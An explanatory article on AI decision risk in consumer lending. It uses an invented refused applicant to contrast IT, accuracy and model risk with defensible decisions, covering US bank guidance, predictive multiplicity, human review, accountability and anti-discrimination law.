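# AI decision risk and IT risk: defensible decisions, human review and audit trails

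## What do IT risk, model risk and decision risk mean?

Decision risk is the risk that an organisation uses an artificial intelligence (AI) system to make, or help make, a decision it cannot justify to those entitled to challenge it. The challenge may come from the affected person (the person the decision is about), a regulator or a court. IT risk and model risk are related, established terms. IT risk is the risk of loss from technology that is unavailable or insecure, or that corrupts or leaks data. Model risk is the bank supervisors' term for harm from relying on a model's output, including when a sound model is used for the wrong purpose. Companies tend to have a department for IT risk, and large banks have one for model risk, but a decision that nobody can justify may fall outside the responsibilities of both.

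In an invented example, a lender uses a model to score 100,000 loan applications a year and refuses those that score below a cut-off. A loan officer signs each refusal. One refused applicant, Ms A, challenges the decision. She wants to know what counted against her, whether the lender had her details right, and who actually decided. The servers were running that day, nobody had broken into them, and over the year the model predicted defaults about as well as the lender expected, but none of this answers her questions.

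### IT risk, accuracy risk and operational risk

Information security specialists sort IT failures by which property the system has lost: availability, confidentiality or integrity. Availability means that authorised users can reach the system and its data when they need them, so the lender loses it if the scoring service goes down for a day. Confidentiality means that only people with permission can see the data, and the lender loses it if applicants' bank statements leak. Integrity means that the data has not been improperly altered or destroyed, whether by malice or by mistake. The lender loses it if a software fault adds a zero to everyone's declared debts.

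Integrity comes closest to Ms A's complaint, but protecting a record from tampering and corruption does not ensure that it is accurate. If a credit bureau sent the lender another woman's default under Ms A's name, and the lender stored the record exactly as it arrived, the file would be wrong even though no one had tampered with it.

Bank supervisors examine IT risk as a separate subject. The US Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) has asked for comments on how it should run its IT examinations. According to FedScoop's *FDIC mulling changes to IT examination program as AI threats grow*, the topics include software patching, ransomware, incident response and the move to encryption that quantum computers cannot break. An examiner could assess all of these without reviewing any of a bank's lending decisions.

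Accuracy risk is the risk that a system's outputs are wrong more often than its use allows. The acceptable error rate depends on the consequences of a mistake, so a film recommender can be wrong far more often than a credit model. Accuracy is measured across many cases. A lender can check whether about fifty of a thousand borrowers with a predicted default rate of 5% defaulted, but it cannot check a 5% prediction against a single borrower. Refusals are even harder to check, because the lender never sees whether the people it turned away would have repaid. Its accuracy figure is therefore based on the applicants it accepted and an assumption about those it refused, including Ms A.

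Banks put much of this under operational risk, a broad category that covers loss from inadequate or failed processes, people and systems, and from outside events. It includes IT failures, fraud by an employee, floods, and refusal letters sent to the wrong address. If Ms A sued and won, the cost to the bank would normally count as an operational loss. But the category covers only the bank's losses, and a refusal that the bank cannot justify costs it nothing if the applicant does not challenge it.

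### Model risk

Of the older terms, model risk comes closest to covering Ms A's case. In 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued guidance known as SR 11-7. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, an opinion piece, traces the guidance to the years before the 2008 financial crisis, when institutions relied on valuation models that underestimated how far losses would move together, and too few independent people questioned those models. On 17 April 2026 the two agencies and the FDIC replaced SR 11-7 with SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). The accompanying bulletin, the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), also withdrew a 1997 bulletin on how examiners should review credit-scoring models, the kind the lender uses.

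The agencies define a model as a complex quantitative method that applies statistical, economic or financial theories to turn input data into quantitative estimates. The definition excludes simple spreadsheet arithmetic and software that follows fixed rules without applying such theories. Ms A's score is therefore the output of a model, but the cut-off alone doesn't count as a model because it is a fixed rule.

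Model risk is then "the potential for adverse financial consequences associated with models", and the agencies note that these may result from decisions made on a model's output. They build up its size from a few parts:

- Inherent risk comes from the model itself: its assumptions, its complexity, the quality of its inputs and the limits of its data.
- Exposure is how much the output matters to the bank's business decisions. A bank can measure it, for instance by the size of the loan portfolio that the model affects.
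- Purpose is a matter of judgement. A model that helps a bank meet regulatory requirements or manage its financial risks generally ranks above one that does neither.

Exposure and purpose together determine a model's materiality, and its overall risk is its inherent risk considered in light of that materiality. A bank may do little with an immaterial model beyond listing it and watching for changes that would make it material. The lender's model would get more oversight because it affects all 100,000 applications and its purpose is to prevent bad loans.

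The Federal Reserve warns in its guidance that even a fundamentally sound model with accurate outputs can carry high model risk if a bank misapplies or misuses it. Suppose the lender's model accurately predicts missed payments on small personal loans. If a manager uses it to judge ten-year business loans, the bank has a serious problem even though the model is no worse than before.

This is close to decision risk but differs in two ways. First, the consequences in the definition are financial, as bank supervisors naturally look first to the bank's finances. Second, the challenge comes from experts. The agencies ask for "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by objective experts with the knowledge, independence and standing to get a model changed. Ms A is questioning one refusal rather than the model, and she has no standing in the bank.

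SR 26-2 covers AI models except generative AI, which produces text, images or other content, and agentic AI, which takes actions towards a goal with little supervision. The agencies excluded these two because they are new and changing fast. They expect the guidance to matter mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The guidance sets no enforceable standards, and supervisors will not criticise a bank solely for departing from it, but the agencies may still act if poor management of model risk leads to a breach of law or to unsafe practice.

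The American Banker piece objects that the agencies removed a framework that did not fit generative and agentic systems and put nothing in its place, even though examiners will keep asking how banks test those systems. It adds that the Government Accountability Office, the audit arm of Congress, had concluded that SR 11-7 was legally a rule, although it was labeled guidance. The objection is strong for a bank whose loan officers work from a chatbot's summary of the file, but much weaker for one that uses an ordinary statistical scorecard, which SR 26-2 still covers.

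Part of the gap has since closed. The OCC said in April that the agencies planned a public request for information on banks' use of AI, and on 4 November 2026 it issued a framework for its own examiners, aimed mainly at generative and agentic systems. The framework uses the term "Super Intelligence" for AI, now the federal government's official name for the technology. National Law Review's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Banks’ Use of “Super Intelligence”* explains that the framework creates no new requirements and no separate category of risk; examiners are to consider how AI adds to or changes the risks that banks already manage. The April principles still apply to models that are neither generative nor agentic, according to Greenberg Traurig's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework for Generative and Agentic Systems* (2026).

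Some of the OCC's guidance to its examiners is closer to Ms A's case than anything in SR 26-2. The framework includes an illustrative ranking of uses in four tiers, based on seven factors listed in Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026), including the decision's consequences and whether the bank can reverse and explain it. Legal 500's *Hallucinated Fees And Rates As A Compliance Risk* (2026) reports that the test for explainability is whether someone can trace an output to a rationale good enough for legal duties such as the adverse action notice, the statement of reasons that a US lender owes a refused applicant. Real-time credit decisioning is in the top tier, and AI-assisted underwriting is in the one below. According to National Law Review, the OCC also recognises that an AI system may take harmful actions while running normally in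 the technical sense. An IT department that monitors only for outages would not detect those actions.

### What counts as a decision

Before we can judge whether a decision was justified, we have to identify it, which is harder than it sounds when a machine is involved. The UK GDPR, Britain's main data protection law, does not define "decision". The regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), suggests a definition in its draft guidance on automated decision-making (ADM), *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026). It describes a decision as a conclusion or outcome that follows consideration or analysis and that may influence actions or engage a person's rights. Under this broad definition, Ms A's low score may already be a decision before the loan officer opens her file, because it influences what the officer does next.

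According to the ICO, a system that only applies a rule a human has already set does not make a decision. If a shop chooses which payment cards to accept and its terminal rejects the others, the shop made the decision. The ICO contrasts this with a lettings platform whose system does make a decision, because it evaluates a person's past tenancies, landlords' ratings, payment behaviour and other signals, then allows or blocks the lease.

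The lender's process mixes the two. Managers chose the cut-off, and the software applies it as mechanically as the card terminal applies its list. But the number compared with the cut-off comes from an evaluation of Ms A, so her case belongs with the lettings platform. If the lender had refused everyone under eighteen, the decision would have been the managers' own.

SR 26-2 draws a similar line by not counting fixed-rule software as a model. Both lines suit their purposes, since the ICO wants to know which decisions a machine took and the bank supervisors want to know which tools need statistical testing. But neither line measures harm. Australia's Robodebt scheme did a great deal of harm by applying a fixed averaging rule to welfare recipients' incomes. The OCC's November framework similarly says that a bank's simple rules-based agent with authority to start transactions could be riskier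 than a sophisticated model that only helps staff with drafting. When software applies a fixed rule, the people who wrote the rule have in effect made the decision, and they have to justify it.

The ICO's wording may still change. According to Mondaq's *The UK ICO’s New Statutory Duty To Produce An AI Code*, the ICO's consultation closed on 29 May 2026, with final guidance due that summer and a statutory code not expected to take effect before 2027.

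### How people use "decision risk"

The term "AI decision risk" appears mostly in writing for managers, where it is loosely defined. CIO Index's *AI Risks in the Enterprise*, a trade article for heads of IT, describes it as arising when plausible but unchecked outputs enter analysis and recommendations, so that decisions look well supported when they are not. This happens without any system failure or alert. AI Time Journal's *Why Business Leaders Need to Understand AI-Mediated Decision Risk* (2026) uses the term for financial loss or brand damage caused by decisions that AI makes or influences.

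Articles like these are evidence of little beyond how people use the term, and their usage differs slightly. The first is about the quality of decisions, some of which could be improved by checking outputs better. The second uses the term so broadly that it covers almost any bad decision that involved AI and harmed the company. Both describe a manager who has to account for a decision and can say only that the AI produced it. CIO Index therefore argues that decisions should be defensible as well as reliable. The definition at the start of this section covers only whether a decision can be defended, so a loan that goes bad is not in itself an instance of decision risk, but refusing a loan without grounds is, even if the applicant would have defaulted.

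US bank examiners have no separate category for decision risk. Under the OCC's framework, a complaint like Ms A's would probably count as compliance risk, or perhaps as credit or operational risk, depending on which part of the bank received it.

Statisticians mean something else again. In decision theory a rule δ turns data X into an action, and a loss function L puts a price on that action when the truth is θ. The risk of the rule is the loss one should expect from it:

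R(θ, δ) = E[L(θ, δ(X))]

where the average runs over the data that the rule might meet. For the lender, X is an application and θ is whether the applicant would repay. Averaging again over the mix of good and bad borrowers gives a single figure to minimise. Suppose that a loan to someone who defaults costs £4,500, and that refusing someone who would have repaid costs £500 in lost profit. If the model puts the chance of default at p, lending has an expected cost of 4,500p and refusing has one of 500(1 − p). The two are equal at p = 0.1, so the cheapest policy refuses everyone whose chance of default is above 10%. An applicant at 12% gets a refusal, at an expected cost of £440 against £540 for the loan. Yet if the model's probabilities are right, 88 out of 100 people in that position would have repaid.

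This cut-off has the lowest risk in the statistician's sense, but it does nothing to ensure that the lender scored the right person's file or can give an honest reason for a refusal. The lender could, and perhaps should, include the cost of lost court cases in its loss function. It would still be minimizing the average loss over 100,000 applications, while the challenge concerns only one of them.

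### Where the people stand

Ms A also asked who decided. Organisations often answer by pointing to a human in the process, and that person's place in it matters a good deal.

A human in the loop must act on each decision before it takes effect. The lender's loan officer is one, because no refusal goes out without the officer's signature. A human on the loop watches a system run by itself and has the practical ability to step in. At the lender, this might be a risk manager who follows the daily refusal rate and can suspend the model. She would notice if refusals doubled overnight, but she would almost certainly miss a single refusal like Ms A's.

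Someone who hears appeals gets involved later still, after the decision has taken effect and only if the affected person complains. The ICO describes a bank whose system sets customers' credit limits by profiling, and a human looks at a case only if the customer challenges the result. In the ICO's view, that decision lacks meaningful human involvement, the standard in UK law for human participation that is more than a formality. An appeal may well correct the outcome for Ms A, but it doesn't help an applicant with the same error in her file who didn't appeal because she assumed the lender was right.

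US supervisors have begun asking whether humans remain involved in key decisions and whether banks can track and audit what AI agents decide, according to unnamed sources in Khaleej Times' *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026). The lender could answer the first question by pointing to the loan officer's signature on every refusal, but the signature doesn't show whether the officer read the file or could have changed the result.

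## How can a secure, available and accurate system make an indefensible decision?

The lender can meet its targets for availability and accuracy and still make thousands of wrong decisions a year. Suppose its scoring service is available 99.9% of the time, so it is down for 8.76 hours a year. If applications arrive evenly around the clock, about 100 of the year's 100,000 arrive during an outage and have to wait. Suppose also that the model is 95% accurate, meaning that it correctly predicts whether 95% of applicants would repay. The other 5% are 5,000 wrong decisions a year. Monitoring software raises an alarm within minutes of an outage, but it misses all 5,000 wrong decisions because it can check that the service returned a score but not whether the applicant will repay.

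If only 5% of applicants would default, a lender could match a model's 95% accuracy by approving everyone.

### Where the risks come apart

The lender can often defend a refusal that turns out to be wrong, since nobody can predict repayment with certainty, but it may be unable to defend a refusal based on a correct prediction.

| Failure at the lender | IT risk | Accuracy risk | Model risk | Decision risk |
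|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outage: the scoring service goes down for a day | Yes | No | No | No |
| Breach: thieves copy applicants' bank statements | Yes | No | No | No |
| Wrong predictions: the model errs more often than the lender allows | No | Yes | Yes | Not by itself |
| Forbidden factor: the model correctly predicts default, but from ethnic origin | No | No | If it costs the lender money | Yes |
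| No statable reason: the refusal is correct, but nobody can say why the lender made it | No | No | If it costs the lender money | Yes |
| Wrong purpose: a model for personal loans judges business loans | No | Probably | Yes | Yes |

The outage would become a decision risk if the lender refused every application it couldn't score. The forbidden factor is harder to spot than the table suggests, because a model can rely on ethnic origin without having a field for it. Postcodes may correlate closely with ethnic origin, and removing them might make the model less accurate. The version that the lender cannot defend would then score higher on an accuracy test. The last row is an example of the misuse of a sound model, which SR 26-2 warns about.

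Accurate predictions can also lead to the wrong action. *De-Risking Automated Decisions* (Caetano, Davis and colleagues, 2022), a report from Australia's Gradient Institute, describes a system from the mid-1990s that predicted which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could decide whom to admit. It tended to rate patients with a history of asthma as low risk. This puzzled the data scientists, since asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, but the doctors knew that hospitals had admitted asthmatic patients immediately and watched them closely, so fewer of them died. The prediction fitted the records, but sending those patients home would have taken away the care that kept them alive. A lender could make the same mistake if customers with past arrears had repaid well only because staff phoned them every month.

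The same report covers a US algorithm that helped choose patients for extra care by predicting their healthcare costs. Black patients had poorer access to care, so their care tended to cost less than that of equally ill white patients, and the algorithm was less likely to select them. Its maker objected that the cost prediction was never meant to be the only consideration. Even so, an algorithm that predicts costs accurately can pick the wrong patients when cost is used as a stand-in for need.

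### Equally accurate models can disagree about one person

Developers can usually build many models that are about equally accurate but decide some individual cases differently. Researchers call this predictive multiplicity, a form of what the statistician Leo Breiman named the Rashomon effect.

There is a limit to how far such models can disagree. When the only possible answers are "will repay" and "will default", two models that disagree about an applicant cannot both be right or both be wrong, so exactly one of them has made an error. If the models make E₁ and E₂ errors, and S of those errors concern the same people, the number of applicants they disagree about is

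D = E₁ + E₂ − 2S

Two models with 5,000 errors each therefore disagree about 10,000 of the lender's applicants if they have no errors in common, about 2,000 if they share 4,000 errors, and about none if they share them all. *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (Marx, du Pin Calmon and Ustun, 2019) gives the maximum disagreement as a rate. If the best model has an error rate of R, a model whose error rate is at most ε higher can disagree with it on at most 2R + ε of cases. With R at 5% and ε at zero, the maximum is 10%.

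They also give a toy problem that reaches the ceiling, with 100 data points and four simple models. If each point is a person, every model gets 25 people wrong, and any two models disagree about 50. For each person, one model gives a different answer from the other three.

Real models tend to share many of their errors, because some cases are hard for all of them. In one set of records on 5,380 US defendants, the best model of a simple type got about a third of its predictions of rearrest wrong, so an equally accurate model could disagree with it on at most 66% of people. Marx and colleagues searched for the most different model that was at most one percentage point less accurate, and found one that changed 17% of the predictions. For 44% of people, at least one model in that range gave a different prediction from the best model. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism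 Risk Assessment* (2026) finds that the number of good models matters less than how far their predictions overlap, so multiplicity may be much milder than a worst-case analysis suggests.

Ordinary modelling choices can also produce a lot of disagreement between models, even when nobody is searching for it. In *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026) built two models for a selective US university by the same method, training one on a single year of past applications and the other on two years. The models scored 86.9 and 87.8 on a standard measure of how well a model ranks people, where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. Each model then sorted the same 19,545 new applicants into ten bands by likelihood of admission, and the two models put 73.2% of the applicants in different bands.

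Admissions officers saw one of the two scores, chosen at random. Where the models disagreed, showing the higher score raised the chance of admission by 0.42 percentage points, which Lee and colleagues could not distinguish from no effect. The result doesn't rule out some influence, because the margin of error allows an effect of about one point at a university that admitted only 5.44% of applicants. It does suggest that people who read a whole file can offset much of the disagreement between models. But the university never used the score as a cut-off, and the lender does, so the choice between two good models can put an applicant on the wrong side of the cut-off before a loan officer opens her file.

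Calibration is a further complication for lenders. This routine adjustment rescales a model's scores so that about 10% of the applicants given a 10% chance of default do default. In *Trustworthy Calibration or Vulnerability?*, Cavus (2026) trained up to 20 models on each of nine public credit datasets and kept those whose ranking score came within 5% of the best, a fairly loose standard. Calibration made badly scaled models agree more often, but when the scores were already good it could make the models disagree more, because the adjustment picked up chance patterns in a small sample and moved people across the cut-off. Cavus warns that someone could pick the calibration method that gives a particular applicant the desired result, and a check of overall performance would not reveal it.

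The lender can estimate how much Ms A's result depended on its choice of model. *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (Frohnapfel, Seyfert and colleagues, 2026) proposes a conflict ratio. The lender trains many models, keeps those of similar accuracy, and calculates the share that gives the minority answer for her. If 200 models qualify and 90 would approve Ms A, her ratio is 90/200, or 0.45, close to the maximum of 0.5. If only two would approve her, it is 0.01, and the lender can at least say that almost any good model would have refused her.

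The ratio is of little use unless the models differ in their training data as well as their settings. Frohnapfel and colleagues tested this on artificial data in which half the cases were designed to be unpredictable. Training ten thousand models on one fixed sample gave a far too low estimate of the conflict, while training 200 models on random redraws from that sample gave an estimate close to the true figure.

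Frohnapfel and colleagues connect the ratio to the EU AI Act, which requires providers of high-risk systems to document accuracy "for specific persons" as well as overall. Their reading of the Act may be hard to enforce. They accept that the Act doesn't explain how to choose those persons, and that checking everyone a system is used on would go beyond what it currently requires of deployers.

Researchers disagree about whether a high ratio makes a refusal arbitrary. *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025), a paper on medical diagnosis, treats a prediction as arbitrary if it depends strongly on which of several equally valid models the hospital happens to use, even if the prediction is correct. Some patients' results depended on the random seed, the number that sets the chance elements of a model's training. *Allocation Multiplicity* (2025) rejects this definition and calls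 a model arbitrary only if it fails to serve the decision-maker's purposes. A near-best model does serve them, so it isn't arbitrary in this sense, although relying on a single model may be unfair for other reasons.

*Allocation Multiplicity* seems right that the lender has to use some model and that picking a good one is reasonable. But that doesn't explain to Ms A why she was refused. If the lender tells her its model is 95% accurate, she can reply that another, equally accurate model might have approved her. The lender needs a reason that concerns her, such as missed payments that really were hers, and needs to explain why it chose this model and this cut-off.

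### What an organisation loses when a machine decides

Human loan officers disagree with one another too, so multiplicity alone doesn't justify going back to them. Caetano and colleagues compare how people and machines go wrong. People get tired, and their opinions, moods and self-interest affect their decisions. Machines don't have these faults and can work at a scale no staff could match, but they lack common sense and follow bad instructions as exactly as good ones. Companies built their safeguards around human failings, and some of those safeguards stop working when a machine makes the decisions.

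Before the lender had a model, the board set a strategy, managers turned it into lending rules, and loan officers applied the rules and used their discretion in cases the rules didn't cover. Companies often check this process with three "lines of defence". The business manages its own risks, a separate risk and compliance team checks that staff follow the rules and use discretion sensibly, and internal audit reports to the board. With a model, managers state an objective, developers turn it into something a machine can optimise, and the software derives detailed rules from past data and applies them.

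Caetano and colleagues sort the losses into gaps in control and gaps in monitoring. Managers have control when they can delegate work and give instructions that produce what they intended. A manager can tell experienced loan officers to lend responsibly and trust them to know roughly what that involves. A developer has to express responsible lending as a number, perhaps without knowing much about lending, and the manager may not understand the result well enough to spot a mistake. Automation also removes the officers' discretion. An officer who sees that a shop assistant has declared an income of £2,800 a year will probably ask whether she left off a zero, but software flags the figure only if someone has programmed it to.

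Monitoring lets managers and the board see what is happening below them. An auditor can ask an officer why she refused a loan, but may be unable to understand a model's rules or find the reason in its records. Officers also hear from unhappy customers and can pass the complaints on, but a refused applicant may not bother to complain to an automated system if she expects nothing to change.

Both gaps are more serious at scale. A careless officer can mishandle only the applications she receives, and a colleague may notice that her refusals look odd. But a mistake in the model can affect every applicant at once, which leaves no unaffected decisions for comparison.

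The analysis presents human decision-making favourably. An officer's account of her own reasoning may be a rationalisation, and Caetano and colleagues acknowledge ample evidence of bias and inconsistency in human decisions. The analysis also assumes that machines have entirely replaced front-line staff. The lender still has an officer sign each refusal, but this preserves the old safeguards only if the officer still applies them.

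### Finding, repairing and owning a bad decision

Outages are obvious, but prediction errors take longer to find because borrowers have to miss payments first. An indefensible refusal may never come to light, because a refused loan cannot default. The lender learns of it if Ms A complains or somebody reviews a sample of refusals, and a complaint helps only if someone listens. Clapton (2024), in *When Computer Says No*, recalls a newspaper column full of companies that kept demanding money from people who had no account with them, and often gave way only when they faced bad publicity.

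Routine checks may miss the problem too. Clapton, an audit manager, points out that software teams normally test a system when they change it, and that suppliers often add features to tools a company has already approved. Sometimes the change is one that nobody would think of as affecting decisions at all. Zhang and Chu (2026), in *Same Model, Different People*, kept the model, the records and the cut-off fixed and varied only the arithmetic that computers used to run the model. Some chips round numbers more coarsely to save time, which shifts each score slightly. A decision can flip only if the score s is at least as close to the cut-off t as the size of the shift δ:

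|s − t| ≤ |δ|

Few people are that close. When a small language model classified 204,204 records, a common faster setting changed 41 decisions on one graphics chip and 39 on another, or about 20 in 100,000, and only some of the people affected were the same on both chips. A larger language model changed much more when Zhang and Chu ran it with software and a compressed number format designed for speed. In a test of predicting people's employment status, the share it selected rose from 45% to 54%. Zhang and Chu caution that faster arithmetic alone did not routinely change the verdict of a fairness audit. But if the lender relied on such a model and its IT department made a similar switch to save money, a nine-point shift would change at least 9,000 decisions a year without causing any downtime.

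Wrong refusals are also harder to repair than an outage. After an outage, engineers restart the service and the 100 delayed applicants get their decisions a few hours late. Correcting a model helps future applicants but not those it has already refused. Suppose the lender discovers that a credit bureau mixed up people with the same name for three months. In that time, the lender received 25,000 applications and refused 5,000. If an officer needs half an hour to check each refusal, the review will take 2,500 hours, more than a year's work for one person. The officer will also need the data and the version of the model from the day of each refusal, because a score from today's model cannot show what happened then. Approving Ms A now may not put things right if she has since borrowed elsewhere at a higher rate.

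Mistakes are easier to correct before a decision takes effect. Caetano and colleagues suggest showing people the data and the provisional decision, and giving them an easy way to point out errors. In their example, a motorist was fined because a camera misread the writing on someone's T-shirt as a number plate. The photographs came with the fine, so the motorist could phone and have it cancelled before paying. If Ms A had received a list of the debts counted against her before the refusal became final, her case might have been settled just as quickly.

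The head of IT is clearly responsible for an outage, but several people could plausibly answer for Ms A's refusal, and each could say it was someone else's responsibility. Caetano and colleagues expect the worst confusion between managers, who don't feel qualified to answer for a model, and developers, who don't think they should answer for a lending policy. They cite Australia's royal commission into misconduct in banking, where at least two case studies in consumer lending involved errors in automated systems that affected customers for a significant period, and nobody accountable noticed the errors or did enough about them. They would hold responsible whoever has the power to delegate the decision, normally the manager who would otherwise have given the work to staff. At the lender that is probably the head of lending, and buying the model from a supplier would not change that.

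### Is decision risk an old risk with a new name?

A compliance officer could fairly object that existing risk categories already cover these cases. A refusal based on ethnic origin breaks discrimination law, so it is a legal risk. British financial firms treat unfair treatment of customers as part of conduct risk. A mixed-up credit file is a process failure, which makes it an operational risk, and using a model for the wrong purpose is a model risk. Caetano and colleagues concede part of the point, noting that guidance on model risk regularly identifies the potential for operational failure. Decision risk adds nothing to a risk register that is just a list of ways to lose money, and a new heading could do harm if two departments each assume that the other is dealing with Ms A.

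The label is more useful for examining decisions that nobody has challenged yet. Suppose the lender cannot give a reason for 500 refusals, five of the applicants complain, and each complaint costs £2,000 to settle. A register that ranks risks by cost might put the £10,000 loss well below a day's outage. Yet the other 495 refusals are just as hard to justify. Counting all 500 gives the lender a measure that doesn't depend on how many applicants know their rights or have time to use them.

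It also brings together checks that different departments make separately. Lawyers can confirm that the lender may use past defaults, modellers can show that past defaults predict future ones, and IT staff can verify that nobody has altered the file. All of them can be right even if nobody has checked that the default on the file belongs to Ms A. Somebody has to be responsible for checking whether this particular refusal is justified.

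That probably doesn't require a new department. If a lender's conduct team already checks the facts, reasons and procedure behind individual refusals, the lender has most of what the "AI decision risk" label can offer and can keep calling the work conduct risk.

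## What makes an automated decision defensible?

An automated decision is defensible if its authority, facts, criteria, reasons and procedure withstand a challenge, whatever its outcome. No single law tests for all of that. But judges have long reviewed the decisions of public officials, legislators have written specific rules for credit and personal data, and decision theorists have studied how to judge a choice made under uncertainty. Their work supports seven tests:

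1. Did the organisation have the authority to make this decision in this way?
2. Were the facts about the affected person correct and relevant?
3. Did the organisation apply lawful criteria?
4. Did it have evidence that the system suits this use?
5. Did it treat like cases alike, without discriminating?
6. Were the reasons it gave its actual reasons at the time?
7. Could the affected person challenge the decision and get a mistake corrected?

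A decision has to pass all seven. A lender that refuses Ms A because of her ethnic origin cannot defend the refusal, even if it gives her that reason honestly.

### Why the outcome doesn't settle it

These questions are about the decision, not its outcome. Decision theorists judge a choice by what the decision-maker knew, or could reasonably have found out, when making it. At the costs used earlier (£4,500 for a default, £500 for refusing someone who would have repaid), lending to an applicant with a 4% chance of default has an expected cost of £180, against £480 for a refusal, so the lender should make the loan. If the borrower then defaults, the lender has lost £4,500, but the decision was still sound, because about one in 25 such borrowers will default and nobody can tell in advance which. A bad decision can also turn out well. An officer who refuses applicants by tossing a coin will sometimes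 turn away someone who would have defaulted, but could never justify the refusal to that person.

People find it hard to judge a decision separately from its outcome. In *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation* (1988), Jonathan Baron and John Hershey described a surgeon's decision to operate, keeping the risks the same, but told some students that the patient had lived and others that he had died. The students rated the decision worse when the patient had died. A committee reviewing a decision because the loan went bad could easily do the same. When it reviews a refusal, it usually has no outcome to consider.

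Judges who review public decisions also distinguish how an official decided from the result. In *Associated Provincial Picture Houses v Wednesbury Corporation* (1947), a cinema owner challenged a council that let the cinema open on Sundays only if it admitted no children under fifteen. The Court of Appeal upheld the condition. It would have intervened if the council had considered irrelevant matters, ignored relevant ones, or reached a decision so unreasonable that no reasonable authority could have made it, but not merely because the judges would have chosen differently.

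US courts ask whether an agency's decision was "arbitrary and capricious". In 1983 the Supreme Court ruled against a road safety regulator that had scrapped a requirement for airbags or automatic seat belts in new cars. The regulator doubted that the belts would save many lives, but it had not considered requiring airbags alone. It might have been allowed to scrap the requirement if it had thought the matter through.

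### Authority, facts and criteria

A public body can do only what the law empowers it to do, so an official who hands a decision to software needs a legal power to do so. A private lender may generally refuse anyone for any reason the law doesn't forbid, but EU data protection law restricts how it decides. Under Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a firm may make a significant decision about someone by automated means alone only if a contract makes this necessary, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. Britain now allows such decisions more freely, with similar safeguards.

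Somebody inside the organisation also has to approve the system. Legal 500's *What AI Underwriting Means For Corporate Lenders* (2026) describes lenders using AI tools to score and rate business borrowers, in many cases without formally adding the tools to the credit policy, the list of models or the testing programme. For AI agents, Crowell & Moring's *OCC's AI Examiner Framework* (2026) suggests that banks may also need written purpose statements and activity records to establish whether the software kept to what the bank had approved.

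English judges expect a public decision-maker to take reasonable steps to find out the facts it needs. Data protection law in the EU and Britain gives people the right to see the personal data that a public or private organisation holds about them and to have errors corrected. A Colorado law will give bank customers similar rights from 1 January 2027. *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (Crosman, 2026) reports that banks will have to show customers all the data that AI used to refuse them a loan or an account, and give them a way to correct it.

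Decision theory gives the lender a reason to check its facts too, but a weak one if it counts only its own losses. Suppose that a default on Ms A's credit file puts her chance of defaulting at 14%, and that without this record she would be at 6%. The lender's cut-off is 10%, so it refuses her. If the record belongs to someone else, the refusal has an expected cost of £470, when a loan would have cost £270. The mistake therefore costs the lender £200. If an officer can check the record for £15, and q is the chance that the record is wrong, checking pays when

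q × £200 > £15

which means when q is above 7.5%. A lender that thinks mix-ups are rarer than that saves money by not looking. But suppose the mistake also costs Ms A £1,000 in extra interest elsewhere. Counting her loss brings the threshold down to 15/1,200, or 1.25%, and a lender that has to justify the refusal to her can hardly leave her loss out.

A public body's criteria have to fit the purpose for which it holds the power, but private lenders have much more freedom. The main US rule against discrimination in lending is Regulation B, written by the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB). The CFPB's *§ 1002.9 Notifications* lists the forbidden grounds as race, colour, religion, national origin, sex, marital status, age (with exceptions), income from public assistance, and the good-faith use of consumer credit rights. Lenders can use other factors, even ones that look odd. The official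 commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*, gives the example of the age of the applicant's car. The lender must disclose this factor if it was an actual reason for the refusal, even though the applicant may not see what it has to do with repaying a loan.

### Suitability and equal treatment

Lawful criteria don't help if the system applies them badly. Much of what US banks follow on testing is non-binding guidance, such as SR 26-2, but some uses are subject to binding rules. Under Regulation B, a lender's scoring system may use age as a predictor only if the system is "empirically derived, demonstrably and statistically sound". It must be built from data on real applicants, validated by accepted statistical methods, and retested periodically.

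Outcomes matter if there are enough of them. If 1,000 borrowers each have a 5% risk of default, the lender should expect 50 defaults, with a standard deviation of √(1,000 × 0.05 × 0.95), or roughly 7. Ninety defaults would be almost six standard deviations above that. A recession could cause this, since borrowers then get into trouble together, so the figure wouldn't prove that the model was unsound when the lender approved it. But a lender that kept using the model without investigating would have trouble defending its later refusals.

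Equal treatment begins with giving applicants with the same relevant facts the same answer, which software often does better than people. Discrimination is harder to avoid, because a consistent rule can still affect groups differently. For example, the lender might use postcodes and, without intending to discriminate, refuse 30% of Black applicants and 15% of white applicants. Under a legal theory called disparate impact, it would have to show a business need for using postcodes, and it could still lose if a less discriminatory method would work as well.

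US federal credit rules no longer recognise that theory. Regulation B had included it since 1977, according to *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections*, a critical account from the National Consumer Law Center. The CFPB removed it in amendments that took effect on 21 July 2026. Legal 500's *Fair Lending Groups Challenge CFPB's Regulation B Amendments* (2026) explains that the CFPB concluded the underlying statute, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, doesn't authorise such claims.

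Campaign groups and others have challenged the amended rule in two federal courts. The plaintiffs in Washington did not ask for a preliminary injunction, and written arguments are due by 12 January 2027 (Mondaq, *Lawsuit Challenging CFPB’s Revised ECOA Rule Moves Forward*). The other case is in Massachusetts, where the NCLC represents the plaintiffs. Rouzer (2026) announced it on the NCLC's behalf in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*. Lenders must follow the amended rule unless a court sets it aside.

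At state level, 14 attorneys general have reaffirmed their support for disparate-impact protections, according to Legal 500's *Consumer Finance Regulatory And Litigation News And Trends* (2026). Steptoe's *CFPB Finalizes Rule Narrowing Fair Lending Regulations* reports that Massachusetts has settled with a student lender, partly over AI models that could disproportionately harm Black, Hispanic and non-citizen applicants. British law also forbids indirect discrimination unless the firm can justify the practice. The lender's postcode rule might therefore survive a US federal claim but fail under Massachusetts or British law.

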